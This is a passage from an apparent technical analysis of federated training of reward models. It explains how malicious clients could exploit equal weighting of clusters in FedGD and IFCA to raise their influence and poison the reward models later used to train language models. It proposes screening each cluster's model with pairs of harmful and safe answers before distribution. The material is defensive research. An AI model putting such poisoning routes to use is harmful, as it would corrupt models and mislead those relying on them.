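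FedBiscuit's equal-sized clusters would mix the five malicious clients with honest ones, who would outvote them. FedGD gives every group equal weight when it trains the shared starting model, which helps an honest minority but would help a malicious one just as much. If FedGD found three groups and the malicious clients formed one, their influence would rise from 5% to a third.

Rejecting unusual clusters would also reject honest minorities, so the server should instead test what each cluster wants the model to do. It can do this without seeing anyone's data, by giving each cluster's reward model pairs of harmful and safe answers and checking which ones score higher. IFCA sends all the cluster models to the selected clients in every round, so the server should test each model before sending it out. If it waited until the end of training, clients would already have copies of any harmful reward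 model and could use them to train their own language models. Members of a cluster whose model fails the test should receive the global model instead.
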